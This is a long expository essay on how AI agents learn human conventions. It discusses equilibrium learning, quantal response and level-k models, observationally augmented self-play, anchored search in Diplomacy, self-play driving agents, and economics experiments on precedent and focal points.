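> *p*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[*U*(A) − *U*(B)])),

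where *U* is the expected payoff and a higher η means fewer mistakes. Zhu and colleagues combined level-1 thinking, this kind of noise and an aversion to risk, and the result scored 82 per cent.

However, the people in this experiment played unfamiliar games without feedback, while a convention develops through repetition. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, review many experiments and find the same systematic departures from equilibrium in people's first responses, but report that players with enough experience of similar games tend strongly to converge to equilibrium. In simple games, even level-1 and level-2 players often make the equilibrium choice.

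The stag hunt shows why a model of first responses can be wrong about an established group. Suppose hunting stag is still worth 2 together and 0 alone, but a hare is worth 1½. A level-1 hunter expects his partner to choose at random, so stag is worth 1 to him on average and he takes the hare. Hunters at every higher level take the hare too. But if the group has hunted stag together for years, the stag equilibrium is a better guide to what its members will do.

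Experienced people still make mistakes, which the strict formula handles badly. Suppose the records of a matching game show 19 drivers on the right and one on the left. Both "everyone keeps right" and "everyone keeps left" give these records a probability of zero, because each rules out at least one driver. The only equilibrium that gives the records a positive probability is the one in which everybody tosses a coin, so the formula would choose it even though the drivers plainly keep right.

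A learner can avoid this by replacing exact best responses with quantal ones. If η is 3, the matching game still has two conventions, but in each, about 7 per cent of drivers are on the wrong side. The records are then about 18,000 times more probable under the convention of keeping right than under coin-tossing.

A model that tolerates too many kinds of mistake stops making testable predictions. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that a quantal response model can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind if the mistakes can follow any pattern. In Selten's terms, the model then allows 100 per cent of patterns, so a few observations no longer pick out anything. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, respond by restricting how mistakes can depend on payoffs, so that the model again makes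 predictions that could turn out false. An equilibrium learner for human groups needs a restriction of this sort, such as the formula for *p*(A).

### Unknown payoffs

A designer can write down the rules of a card game, but a newcomer to a community usually has to infer what people want (their payoffs) from how they behave. The same behaviour can be consistent with many different payoffs. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that if every payoff is zero, any behaviour is an equilibrium.

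Suppose all the records show people driving on the right. They may want to match each other, as in the matching game, or they may simply like the right-hand side and score 1 for using it whatever anyone else does. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, but the second allows only one equilibrium. A learner that infers the second will rule out keeping left as a possible convention, and will predict that people keep right even if others start to keep left. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this problem is general, because payoffs that explain one observed equilibrium can greatly change what the other equilibria are. Barbara and colleagues add that a policy trained on inferred payoffs may do arbitrarily badly in the real game.

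Occasional slips also make it harder to infer payoffs from behaviour. If a driver always keeps right, an observer who assumes an exact equilibrium can conclude that right is at least as good for the driver as left. But if the driver keeps left once in ten thousand trips, the observer must conclude that the two are equally good. Barbara and colleagues use a case like this to prove that, in general, no fixed number of observations is enough to estimate the range of possible payoffs. Estimation becomes possible if the observer assumes only that play is close to equilibrium.

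One partial remedy is to limit what the payoffs can be. In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) treat each driver's payoff as a weighted sum of known features, which might include risk and comfort. They then look for the weights and the correlated equilibrium that together make the observed actions most probable. This is the constrained-likelihood method, except that the payoffs are also estimated. They apply it to simulated traffic at junctions without signals.

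More varied evidence also helps. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify what a single agent wants. In the driving example, the learner would benefit from seeing the same people drive in a country that keeps left. If they switch sides, they care about matching other drivers. This is only an analogy, because the paper's result concerns one agent acting alone.

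### When several equilibria fit

Even a learner with the right payoffs may have records that fit more than one equilibrium. If town and rural traffic never meet, for example, a hundred observations in town still leave open whether rural drivers keep left or right. The learner can look for records from rural roads, where the remaining equilibria differ, or choose an action that does reasonably well under both, such as slowing down.

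It can also adopt a rule for choosing among the possibilities. Waugh and colleagues choose the prediction with maximum entropy, the most uncertain one that satisfies their constraint. This guards against the worst case, but for the rural roads it would give even odds on left and right, so a driver couldn't use it to choose a side.

Another common approach is to assume enough noise in people's choices that only one equilibrium remains. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) uses quantal responses for this purpose in two-player zero-sum games, where they guarantee a unique equilibrium. This approach is of little use for conventions, because enough noise to leave a single equilibrium also removes the conventions. In the matching game, the two conventions survive as long as η is above 2. At 2 or below, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each option with equal probability.

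### The cost of finding equilibria

A computer can check 1,024 patterns instantly. With a hundred kinds of junction there would be about 10³⁰ patterns, and real driving has far more states. Finding even one equilibrium is hard in general. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues note that the problem is PPAD-complete, so no fast general method is known, and that quantal response equilibria are no easier to find.

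Correlated equilibria take much less computation to find than ordinary equilibria, because the conditions that define them are linear and standard optimisation methods can handle them. Players who keep adjusting their behaviour to reduce regret also approach correlated equilibria over time, so these equilibria are a plausible description of real groups. However, they constrain behaviour less, so the matching game has three ordinary equilibria but infinitely many correlated ones, including every arrangement in which both drivers use a public signal to choose the same side.

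A learner does not have to list equilibria to reach one. Lerer and Peysakhovich use the observations to steer self-play towards the group's convention. This makes the method practical, but training may settle on the wrong equilibrium or on none.

### What an imitator could do instead

An imitator with a strong prior, meaning a firm assumption about likely behaviour before it sees any data, can sometimes match the equilibrium learner. If it assumes that drivers keep to the same side everywhere, it also needs only one observation for all ten kinds of junction. It needs no information about payoffs, and if drivers are consistent, it will be right even where the junctions are strategically independent. It will be wrong where a stable arrangement requires people to act differently from each other, as when a phone call drops and only one person should ring back.

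An imitator can also make up for a weak prior with data. Zhu and colleagues scored their models against a neural network, set at 100 per cent, that had no game theory built in. This network learned to predict people's choices directly from the payoff table, and it trained on so many games that it could make predictions for ones it had not seen, so it did much more than clone behaviour in one game. When they put neural networks inside a level-*k* model with quantal responses, the combined model scored 97 per cent, so most of what the plain network had learned was compatible with a theory of strategic reasoning.

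The unseen games in that test were of the same type as the training games, and large datasets help less when new cases are really different. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared economic models with flexible machine-learning methods at predicting how people value lotteries. As Liang recounts, the flexible methods predicted better within a single dataset, but the economic models extrapolated better to different lotteries. This supports the idea that theory helps with transfer, although valuing a lottery involves no other players.

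A large language model can combine a broad prior with some theory. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning, and chose the mixture that best fitted people's behaviour in one small game. They then constructed 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the instructed model assigned people's choices 1.38 times as much probability as equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model related to level-*k*. People were again playing each game for the first time, which is where equilibrium predicts least well.

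The theory in the instructions mattered. The instructed model beat GPT-4o without instructions by a factor of 1.54, which suggests that the uninstructed model predicted these choices no better than equilibrium did. Manning and Horton also tried instructions with no relevant theory, such as telling the model to act as a historical figure or a Myers-Briggs personality type. Some of these matched people's behaviour in one version of the original game but not in others.

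## Combining self-play with a few observations of a group

Lerer and Peysakhovich added a small amount of imitation to self-play, so that a few records of the group's behaviour steer training towards its convention. This method, which they call observationally augmented self-play, avoids searching through every equilibrium.

### The combined objective

The agent trains in a simulator before it meets the group. Learners fill every role in the simulated game, including the roles that the group's members will later play. Each learner *i* adjusts its policy to increase

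> *Jᵢ*(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ log πᵢ(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over the recorded states and actions for role *i*. The first term is the reward that the learner can expect alongside the other learners' current policies, and ordinary self-play increases this term alone. The second term is the behavioural cloning objective. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts, and Lerer and Peysakhovich set it to 1 in all their experiments.

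In each round of training, the learners play together, and each learner estimates which of its actions brought more reward than expected. It also draws a batch of 20 recorded actions, then adjusts its network to make both kinds of action more likely. When the policies settle, one learner leaves the simulator and joins the real group.

The simulated partners need the imitation term as much as the agent does. If only the agent imitated drivers who keep right, and its partners drifted to the left, every collision would push the agent to the left too. When there are records for every role, the whole simulated population tends towards the group's convention, and the agent learns to respond to that.

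### Avoiding equilibria that the game does not have

A more direct approach would be to force the learners to take the recorded action whenever they reach a recorded state. Lerer and Peysakhovich give an example in which this creates an equilibrium that the real game lacks. Five agents each choose A or B and score one point for every other agent that makes the same choice. In the real game, the stable outcomes are all five choosing A or all five choosing B.

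Suppose that one agent must always choose A. The other four can settle on B, where each scores 3 and would score only 1 by switching. The fifth agent scores 0 and would score 4 by joining them if it could. Training could stop at this four–one split, which no real group would sustain.

An imitation term with a fixed weight has a weaker form of the same effect, so in theory it can also add equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest shrinking λ towards zero during training, so that only the real payoffs remain at the end. They kept λ fixed in their experiments, but the resulting policies still fitted the groups they tested.

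Another way to avoid the problem is to use the records only to choose where learning starts. The starting point does not change the payoffs, so it cannot create an equilibrium, but it can affect which one the learners reach. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that equilibrium.

### When observations enlarge the basin

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a theorem about a simple learning rule for two players. Each player starts with a random policy, changed to take the recorded action in every recorded state. The players then take turns switching to a best response to the other's current policy, without using the records again.

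The theorem requires a condition called Markov strategic complements. Roughly, the more consistently your partner follows a convention, the more reason you have to follow it. More precisely, let *A* be an equilibrium. One policy is at least as close to *A* as another if, in every state, it either agrees with the other policy or does what *A* prescribes. The condition holds if, whenever one player's policy moves closer to *A*, the other player's best response also moves closer or stays the same.

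If a game meets this condition and the alternating best responses always settle down, records drawn from *A* never shrink its basin of attraction. There is also at least one observation that makes the basin larger. The proof has two parts:

1. Take a starting policy that already leads to *A*. Overwriting some of its actions with recorded ones brings it closer to *A*. By the condition, every later best response is then at least as close to *A* as it would have been without the records. The original sequence eventually reaches *A*, so the new one must reach it too.
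2. Take a starting policy that does not lead to *A*, and change it to match *A* one state at a time. After the last change it is *A* itself, so at some state the change must have carried it into the basin. An observation of that state can therefore rescue a starting policy that would otherwise have led elsewhere.

The country with ten connected kinds of junction illustrates the possible gain. Suppose two drivers learn there by alternating best responses. A driver's best response is to keep everywhere to the side that the other driver uses at more kinds of junction, or to the left if there is a five–five tie. If the starting policy picks a side at random for each kind of junction, both drivers end up on the right about 38 per cent of the time. One record of keeping right raises this to 50 per cent, four records raise it to 89 per cent, and six guarantee it.

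An exact equilibrium learner would need only one record in the same country. Steering the starting point is practical in large games, but it loses some of the data efficiency that made equilibrium learning attractive.

The theorem does not cover the neural networks in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments. A programmer cannot simply overwrite what a network does in one state, and a few corrected states will not generalise until the network has learned something about the game, so the full method keeps the imitation term throughout training. Later systems for Diplomacy, driving and, in 2026, Hanabi have also combined a reward with a pull towards recorded or imitated play.

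### Experiments with traffic, language and hunting

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, ten agents moved around a grid. An agent scored 1 for reaching its goal, lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. It could see only its goal's relative position and any agents nearby. The collision penalty had to grow gradually over the first half of training, because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving.

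Of 20 runs of plain self-play, some settled on the left side of the road and others on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich then put a newly trained agent among nine agents from a finished run. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten roles, were enough to guide the new agent to the group's side. A behavioural clone trained on the same observations performed poorly.

The language game had a speaker, a listener and three coloured landmarks. Only the speaker knew which landmark was the goal. It could send the listener one of 20 symbols, and the listener then moved. Both scored higher the closer the listener got to the goal. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so at least that many incompatible languages are possible, and separately trained pairs could not communicate.

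Cloning worked for the speaker, which only has to learn one symbol for each of three landmarks. It failed badly for the listener, which has to learn how to move towards a landmark as well as what the symbols mean. With fewer than 1,024 observations, the listener's scores were too low to fit on the paper's chart. The combined method did well with relatively few observations, because the listener learns how to move from self-play and needs observations only to learn what the symbols mean.

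However, the equilibrium assumption does little to help a learner fill in a missing word. A learner that knows the symbols for red and green still has 18 candidates for blue, so the listener's advantage over a clone probably came mostly from practice in the simulator.

The third experiment was a stag hunt on an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. An agent scored 1 for stepping on a plant. If both agents stepped on the stag together, each scored 5, but an agent that reached it alone got nothing. Early in training, a partner rarely arrives at the right moment, so hunting seldom earns points. Agents trained by self-play alone did not learn to hunt together in any run.

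Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs to produce hunters for the test, so they made plants worthless and gave a small reward of 0.1 for reaching the stag alone. They then trained new agents under the original payoffs, with records of the hunters' behaviour. With a moderate number of records, these agents often learned to hunt, and they scored almost as much as two hunters who had trained together. They also did better than pairs trained together by plain self-play. This is the strongest of the three results, because the records led the agents to a better equilibrium that agents repeatedly failed to reach by self-play alone.

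All three experiments compare the combined method with pure self-play and pure cloning. None includes a modelling learner, which would get similar practice, so the experiments do not show how much the equilibrium assumption itself contributed.

The test partners were also trained agents that had already settled into stable behaviour, so the first premise of the argument for equilibrium learning, that the group is at or near an equilibrium, was true by construction. The traffic and language partners had even learned from the same rewards as the newcomer. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave interaction with people and games in which the players' interests partly conflict to future work.

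### Diplomacy with human players

The board game Diplomacy provided a test with both human players and conflicting interests. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. They choose their orders simultaneously, and one player's units can support another's. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they can offer and recognise cooperation only through their moves.

Self-play from scratch works badly in the full game of no-press Diplomacy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier agent, DORA, that learned this way. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game with six agents that played like humans. Starting its training from a clone of human play helped, but self-play still drifted away from equilibria that suited people.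 Using human data only as a starting point may therefore not be enough in a large game, even though it avoids creating false equilibria.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) keeps the human data in force while the agent plans its moves. Its method, piKL, first clones human play to get an "anchor" policy τ. It then searches for an equilibrium of a modified game in which each player maximises

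> *u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ).

Here *u* is the expected reward and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy π departs from the anchor. Once the search settles, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to τ(*a*) · e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the average reward for that action. A large λ keeps the player close to human habits, while a small one makes its choices depend mostly on reward.

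λ also affects which conventions can be equilibria. Suppose the anchor keeps right 90 per cent of the time in the matching game and both drivers follow this formula. If λ is 1, each driver keeps right about 96 per cent of the time in the only equilibrium. If λ is 0.1, there is also an equilibrium in which both drivers almost always keep left, so a weak anchor does not rule out the wrong convention.

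In Diplomacy, anchored search with a λ of 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as the clone did and played much better. With a λ of 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy. A system can therefore give some weight to rewards and still model people accurately, and the anchor weakens a strong player little, if at all.

Bakhtin and colleagues drew λ from a range of values, to represent a population in which some people follow habit more closely than others. They also let the agent use a different λ for itself from the ones it assumes for other players. This puts the three learners from the start of the discussion on a single scale:

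- If λ is high for everyone, the agent behaves like a clone.
- If λ is high for the others and low for the agent, it plays a best response to cloned humans, as a modelling learner does.
- If λ is low for everyone, it plays an ordinary equilibrium.

The agent Diplodocus modelled other players as staying closer to human habits than it did itself. It was therefore mainly a modelling learner, but in its model people also responded to rewards and to one another.

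Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one AI player, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and came first and third in a rating that adjusts for opponents. This is better evidence about human groups than the earlier experiments, because nobody had arranged for these people to be in equilibrium. However, the tournament does not isolate the effect of conventions, because a player can also win at Diplomacy by outmanoeuvring the others.

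### Driving without human data

Some driving agents learn entirely by self-play, which seems to conflict with the lesson from Diplomacy. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to control every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. The agents covered 1.6 billion kilometres without human driving data. The policy beat the best previous systems on three benchmarks, one of which includes places with left-hand and right-hand traffic. When set to prioritise safety, its agents averaged 17.5 years of driving among themselves between incidents.

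The map gave these agents the direction of each lane, and the reward favoured driving in that direction, so they did not have to discover which side to drive on. Training also used mirror images of the maps, which turn a road network for right-hand traffic into one for left-hand traffic. An agent could therefore do well on either side by following the lane directions. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid, by contrast, nothing favoured either side, so the correct side depended on which one the other agents used.

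Another convention came from a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light. The reward did not specify how to take turns when lanes merge or how to cross a junction without signals, but the agents became good at both. However, they learned this among copies of themselves with varied goals and driving styles. In the benchmarks, simple programs controlled the other vehicles (in one benchmark, along paths that human drivers had taken), so the tests did not show how well the agents would take turns with people.

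In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the system and looked more closely at what self-play adds. They trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them on particular traffic rules.

| Rule | What the map or reward supplied | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at red lights | A penalty for crossing a red stop line | Sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane |
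| Turn from the correct lane | Waypoints along legal routes, but no specific reward | Failed in only 1 of 128 tests |
| Give way at a stop line when joining a main road | A visible line, but no reward for giving way | The car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of tests |
| Let a waiting pedestrian cross | No reward for stopping | Stopped in 39 per cent of tests |

At the stop lines, the agents solved the coordination problem without adopting the human convention. In each of 63 tests, two cars approached a junction on course to collide, and they avoided a collision every time. But the car on the side road, which should have waited, went first in more than half of the tests. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one test, so the agents were apparently relying on other cues. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and the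 agents had no practice with drivers who expected this.

Sisask and colleagues used networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and their agents drove much worse on the same benchmark, so larger models might learn more of the rules. The two systems may also have had different rewards. In their main text, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention a penalty for running stop signs, but their detailed list of rewards includes one only for running red lights.

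Scaling up self-play does not by itself give an agent a reason to prefer the human rule over another that works equally well among copies of itself. Designers can add a reward for each missing rule, but Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to check whether a car had given way. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

### Adding a little human driving

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) applied the anchoring approach to driving and cites Lerer and Peysakhovich's method as a predecessor. *SPACeR* (2025) replaced the small set of demonstrations with a large pretrained model of human driving and used it to reward the agents for human-like behaviour during training.

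Cornelisse and colleagues then asked how little human data would be enough. They cloned a policy from a small sample of US driving and used it as the anchor during self-play. The reward was only +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Their anchor influences the agent in every state that self-play visits, whereas the imitation term in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method applies only to the recorded states. In unrecorded states, however, the anchor's guidance is extrapolated from the recordings.

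The researchers tested each agent among replays of human drivers and counted the collisions that were its own fault.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% |

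Half an hour of human driving data was enough to make the combined method safer than imitation trained on about 2,500 times as much. Giving the combined method more data did not clearly reduce collisions further. On the 200 hardest scenarios, however, the anchored agents' collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

The human data seems to have changed how fast and how courteously the agents drove more than which side of the road they chose. Without it, their positions differed from those of the human drivers by about 13.3 metres along the road but only 2.4 metres across it. They finished their trips in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 with the anchor. The anchored agents also left larger gaps, cut in less and gave way more at junctions. All the agents had starting positions and goals from human recordings, so even those without an anchor had some indication of which way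 traffic flowed.

Replayed drivers do not react to the agent, so they are an incomplete test of coordination. If the agent expects a driver to slow down and let it in, the driver still follows the recorded path at the recorded speed. An agent can pass the test by staying out of the way, even if it cannot negotiate a junction with a person who is also watching it.

The choice of training partners also seems to matter. Cornelisse and colleagues trained other agents directly among the replayed drivers, to learn a best response to recorded people. These agents had an even lower at-fault rate in the replay test, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but it rose to 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove among copies of themselves. Anchored self-play did better with partners that react.

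Self-play does not always bring this kind of advantage. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained with up to ten copies of itself on the road with one that was the only driver being trained. The two had similar average scores over six evaluations. Much of the benefit that researchers attribute to self-play in driving may come simply from practising in a simulator.

### Moving the convention to another city

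An anchor from one country can also help an agent learn to drive in another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* starts with a clone of Boston drivers and trains it further by self-play on a map of Singapore, using the original clone as the anchor and no recordings of Singapore drivers. The share of trips that reached their goal rose from 42 per cent to 87–94 per cent, depending on how the designer balances success against realism.

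The reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road, and the anchor came from drivers who keep right. The agents therefore had to learn to keep left from the map, which includes the direction of traffic, and from the simulated trips laid out on it. This is a useful way to adapt an agent, but the agents did not infer the convention from other drivers' behaviour.

The side of the road also explains little of the improvement. When the researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the original Boston clone's success rate rose only from 42.3 to 44.0 per cent. Most of the gain from self-play came from staying on the road in an unfamiliar street layout. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent of trips, while those that involved a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent.

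Agents from five separate training runs drove together as successfully as agents from the same run. In one comparison, the success rate was 94.3 per cent in both self-play and cross-play. The paper attributes this to the shared anchor, which makes the runs less likely to settle on different conventions. All the runs also used the same map, so the agents had the same information about which side of the road to use.

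Local driving customs that do not appear on a map remain a problem for this approach. A version that also trained on 3,200 recorded scenarios from Singapore did only modestly better. This is weak evidence that such customs matter little, because the realism measure does not directly assess signalling, horn use or courtesy gestures, and in the main tests the same policy controlled every moving vehicle.

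## How people carry conventions into new games

People who share a convention regularly meet situations that it does not quite cover. If they still coordinate, they have carried over something from the old situation, which may be an action, a principle for choosing among equilibria, or a belief about what other people will do. Economic experiments help distinguish these possibilities, and the results are evidence about whether people generalise like copying learners or like equilibrium learners.

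### What counts as doing the same thing

In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system once cut off local calls after three minutes. By convention, the original caller rang back while the other person waited.

Suppose Ann and Ben know no convention for who rings back when a call is cut off, and have only one precedent. Ann rang Ben, the line went dead, and Ann rang back. The next time the line goes dead, Ben has made the call. Doing the same thing as before could mean that the original caller, now Ben, rings back, or that Ann does. If Ann follows the first rule and Ben the second, each will wait for the other to ring. *The Ambiguity of Precedent* (2012) discusses Lewis's version of this case, in which whatever either person does resembles what they did before.

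More calls would eliminate one of these two rules, but other rules would still fit. For example, every call so far might fit both "the original caller rings back" and "the original caller rings back until the end of the year and waits after that".

Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that the same difficulty arises even when the game stays the same. Suppose two players of the matching game have just matched on the left for the first time. One expects them to stay on the left, and the other expects them to alternate between left and right. They would match every round if both followed the same rule, and their one match so far fits either rule, but in the next round they will choose different sides. Ten rounds on the left would rule out simple alternation, but not "ten rounds on the left, then ten on the right". Goyal and Janssen call this the Projection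 problem.

Goyal and Janssen conclude that people need some conventions already in order to develop others. They argue that two theories of how people learn to coordinate each rely on an unstated convention. In Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller's theory, players choose an optimal rule for the whole series of rounds, but there is usually more than one, and the unstated convention is about which to choose. In Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's theory, players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which leads to equilibrium if their initial beliefs meet certain restrictions, and the unstated convention is about which beliefs to start with.

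This is a problem for equilibrium learners as well as imitators. "Always left" and "alternate" are both equilibria of the repeated game, so a learner that knows a group is in equilibrium still can't tell which of the two the group is following. Links between situations can narrow the possibilities, as they did in the country with ten connected kinds of junction, but a new game often has no such link.

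### Why people draw the same analogies

Lewis answered that precedents work because "we happen uniformly to notice some analogies and ignore others". He offered this as a fact about people and did not try to show that reason requires it. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, the economist Robert Sugden turns it into practical advice that people should assume past behaviour will continue in the way that seems most natural to them, then do whatever is best for them if it does. In *Salience, inductive reasoning and the emergence of conventions*, he argues that conventions can emerge spontaneously only among people who share a sense of what stands out.

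Robin Cubitt and Sugden reconstructed Lewis's reasoning more formally in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). Let *A* be the fact that original callers in Oberlin have always rung back. Ann, who now lives there, can reason as follows:

1. She has reason to believe *A*, and *A* leads her to expect that the original caller will ring back.
2. *A* also gives her reason to think that Ben, another resident, believes *A*.
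3. She has reason to think that Ben draws the same conclusion from *A* as she does.
4. She can therefore expect Ben to expect that the original caller will ring back.

Ben can reason in the same way about Ann, and both can go on to higher levels of expectation. An ambiguous precedent causes trouble at the third step, because if Ann takes the same history to mean "the original caller rings" and Ben takes it to mean "Ann rings", she will be wrong about what he expects.

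People can follow a convention together without understanding it in the same way. *Frames, reasoning, and the emergence of conventions* (Campigotto, 2020) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who meet in a bar every week. Alice thinks they are friends and that Bob sees it the same way, but Bob is in love with her. The convention survives Alice's misunderstanding because both have correct expectations about where to be each week. It might not survive a change of circumstances. If the bar closed, Alice might think the natural replacement was a quiz night with her other friends, while Bob might think it was dinner for two.

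An observer who sees only the weekly meetings can't tell which analogy either person would draw. An artificial agent that learns a human convention has the same problem, whether it copies the behaviour or computes an equilibrium that fits it.

### Options that stand out

People can often coordinate in a game they have never played before. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to write down "heads" or "tails" and try to match a partner they could not talk to. Matching on either word earns the same payoff, yet a large majority in such experiments write "heads".

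In a 1994 experiment, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden rewarded people for naming the same day of the year as a partner, and 44 per cent chose 25 December. Far fewer people chose it when they only had to name a day. Two people from the rewarded group would both choose 25 December about 19 per cent of the time, whereas two people who picked days at random would match about 0.3 per cent of the time.

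The players brought beliefs about one another into the game. An equilibrium learner would need similar knowledge of their culture to choose among 365 equally good solutions.

Researchers disagree about how people reason in such games. On Lewis's account, some people pick the option that stands out because they have no better reason for choosing, others pick it because they expect this, and so on. This resembles a level-*k* model in which the level-0 player picks a favourite instead of choosing at random. The alternative is team reasoning, in which each player asks which rule would work best if both followed it, and then follows that rule. The philosopher Gerald Postema takes the related view that people identify salient options through a shared form of practical reasoning, rather than just responding to whatever catches their attention.

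Level-*k* theory and team reasoning make different predictions when the odd one out is unpopular. Suppose the options are three attractive seaside resorts and one industrial town. A level-*k* player will try to guess which resort most people like best. Two team reasoners may both choose the town, because it is the only option of its kind. In 2010, Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden compared the theories in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported a model close to level-*k*. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context. An agent therefore cannot rely on a single model of how its human partners will find a focal point.

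### The first median

To study precedents that arise during play, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, had people choose whole numbers from 1 to 7. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, sets out the design. The players were in groups of nine and learned the group's median choice after each round. In the main version, a player who chose *e* when the median was *M* earned

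> 0.60 + 0.10*M* − 0.05(*M* − *e*)² dollars.

Every player wanted to choose a number close to the median and preferred the median to be high. The game had seven equilibria in which all nine players chose the same number. In these, each player earned from 70 cents, if everyone chose 1, to $1.30, if everyone chose 7.

With three minor exceptions, every group settled completely on the median of its first round. A group that started with a median of 4 stayed there because anyone who moved to 7 alone would have earned only 55 cents that round instead of $1.00.

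This is a strong effect of precedent, but it does not distinguish copying from equilibrium reasoning, because someone who copies the last median and someone who works out a best response to it will choose the same number. *Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017) reports little sign that the groups carried their precedent with them when they moved to another version of the median game.

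Part of the effect may have come from the people in the groups rather than from precedent. A group of cautious people might choose low numbers in every round, whatever happened in the first. Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, tested this with a simpler game for seven players. Choosing 0 always paid $3, while choosing 1 paid $5 if most of the group chose 1 and $1 otherwise. After two rounds, he removed one player and divided the other six into two groups of three, which played one more round. All 12 small groups kept to the majority choice of the previous round.

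In other sessions, four of the seven players were computers that all made the same randomly determined choice. This fixed the majority for two rounds, and the three human players then played the last round together. All nine groups with a good precedent kept it, but seven of the ten with a bad precedent abandoned it. The estimated effect of precedent was 30 percentage points, compared with 100 in the all-human sessions.

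Al-Ubaydli concludes that naturally occurring precedents exaggerate the effect of precedent, partly because risk-averse people tend to end up in groups with bad precedents. However, the players also knew that computers had set the precedent and had now left. They could learn nothing from it about the two people they were about to play with, so they had less reason to follow it. If that is why the effect shrank, people were using precedent as evidence about their partners, not just repeating what had happened before.

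### Stag hunts with shuffled labels

In *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2000) had people play a series of stag hunts whose payoffs and labels changed from round to round, so that players could not succeed by repeating a labelled action. Cooper and Van Huyck repeated the experiment with lower stakes.

Players in a group of eight played 75 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, they chose between a safe option, which gave *y* points whatever the partner did, and a risky option, which gave 370 points if both players chose it and nothing if only one did. The value of *y* varied at random between 1 and 369, and every payoff in a round also included the same small random bonus. The two options often swapped places on the screen, so the rule "choose the top row" was useless.

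Both players choosing the safe option and both choosing the risky one are equilibria in every round. Three principles could help a group to choose between them:

- Take the option that is best if both players choose it, which is always the risky one.
- Take the option with the best guaranteed payoff, which is always the safe one.
- Take the option that does better against a partner who tosses a coin, which is the risky one if *y* is below 185 and the safe one if it is above.

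In the first round, 51 per cent of choices fitted the first principle. Over the last 15 rounds, eight of the 12 groups followed it at least 80 per cent of the time, and a ninth group fell just short of that. No group settled on either of the other two principles. This agrees with the original finding from 2000 that groups which develop a convention choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone.

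Following this principle takes some confidence in other people. If *y* is 100, the risky option is better on average when the partner chooses it more than 27 per cent of the time. If *y* is 300, the partner has to choose it more than 81 per cent of the time.

The players had learned a principle for choosing equilibria, or something that works like one. They can't have been copying only labels and positions, but they could still have been imitators who described each option by its payoffs and had learned to pick "the option with the highest payoff if we match". How well such a learner generalises depends on whether it describes the options in the right terms.

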